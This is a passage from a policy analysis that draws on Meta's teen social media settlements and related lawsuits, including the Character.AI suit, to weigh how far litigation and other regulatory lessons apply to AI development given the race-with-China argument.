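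Meta's settlement with the other states is more secure than the verdicts because the company agreed to it. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes payments of up to $17.1 billion to 47 states and a separate deal of more than $1 billion for Texas. Teenagers would generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The California Attorney General said only a parent could lift the overnight block.

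The settlement leaves open lawsuits by injured users and school districts, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. At least one of those lawsuits was settled before a verdict. Meta settled the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last defendant, then settled too, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

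Courts thus imposed limits on teenagers' use that Congress had never passed. Arguing that the United States must beat China would do little to help an AI company in the same position, because a jury in a negligence case decides whether the company took reasonable care, and China's progress does not excuse a failure to do so. Lawsuits have also come sooner for AI than they did for social media. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide go forward, less than three years after the service opened to the public.

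But courts are slow, and they usually act after the damage is done. The New Mexico privacy verdict came eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, long enough for any AI model to become obsolete. Meta can afford its penalties, but people with claims against a bankrupt company like Character.AI may collect little. No award could make up for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Lawsuits can partly replace legislation on injuries to individual users, but not the testing of a dangerous model before its release.

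### The lessons compared

| Lesson | Effect of the race claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act before the industry is entrenched | Weakens it for limits on training, leaves it standing for reporting rules | Limits can cost months, reports only days or weeks |
| Do not grant broad immunity early | Mostly leaves it standing | Companies pay damages after a harm and can keep training meanwhile |
| Require data access and audits | Leaves it standing but favors confidential audits | Officials need the results, but wide access makes theft easier |
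| Let states experiment | Weakens it for building models, leaves it standing for using them | Developers train one model for the whole country |
| Build coalitions around children | Leaves it standing | Rules for children's products barely slow frontier research |
| Expect courts to act | Leaves it standing for injuries to individuals | A rival's progress does not excuse negligence |
| Repeat the light touch of the 1990s | Strengthens the motive but not the evidence | American dominance had several other causes |
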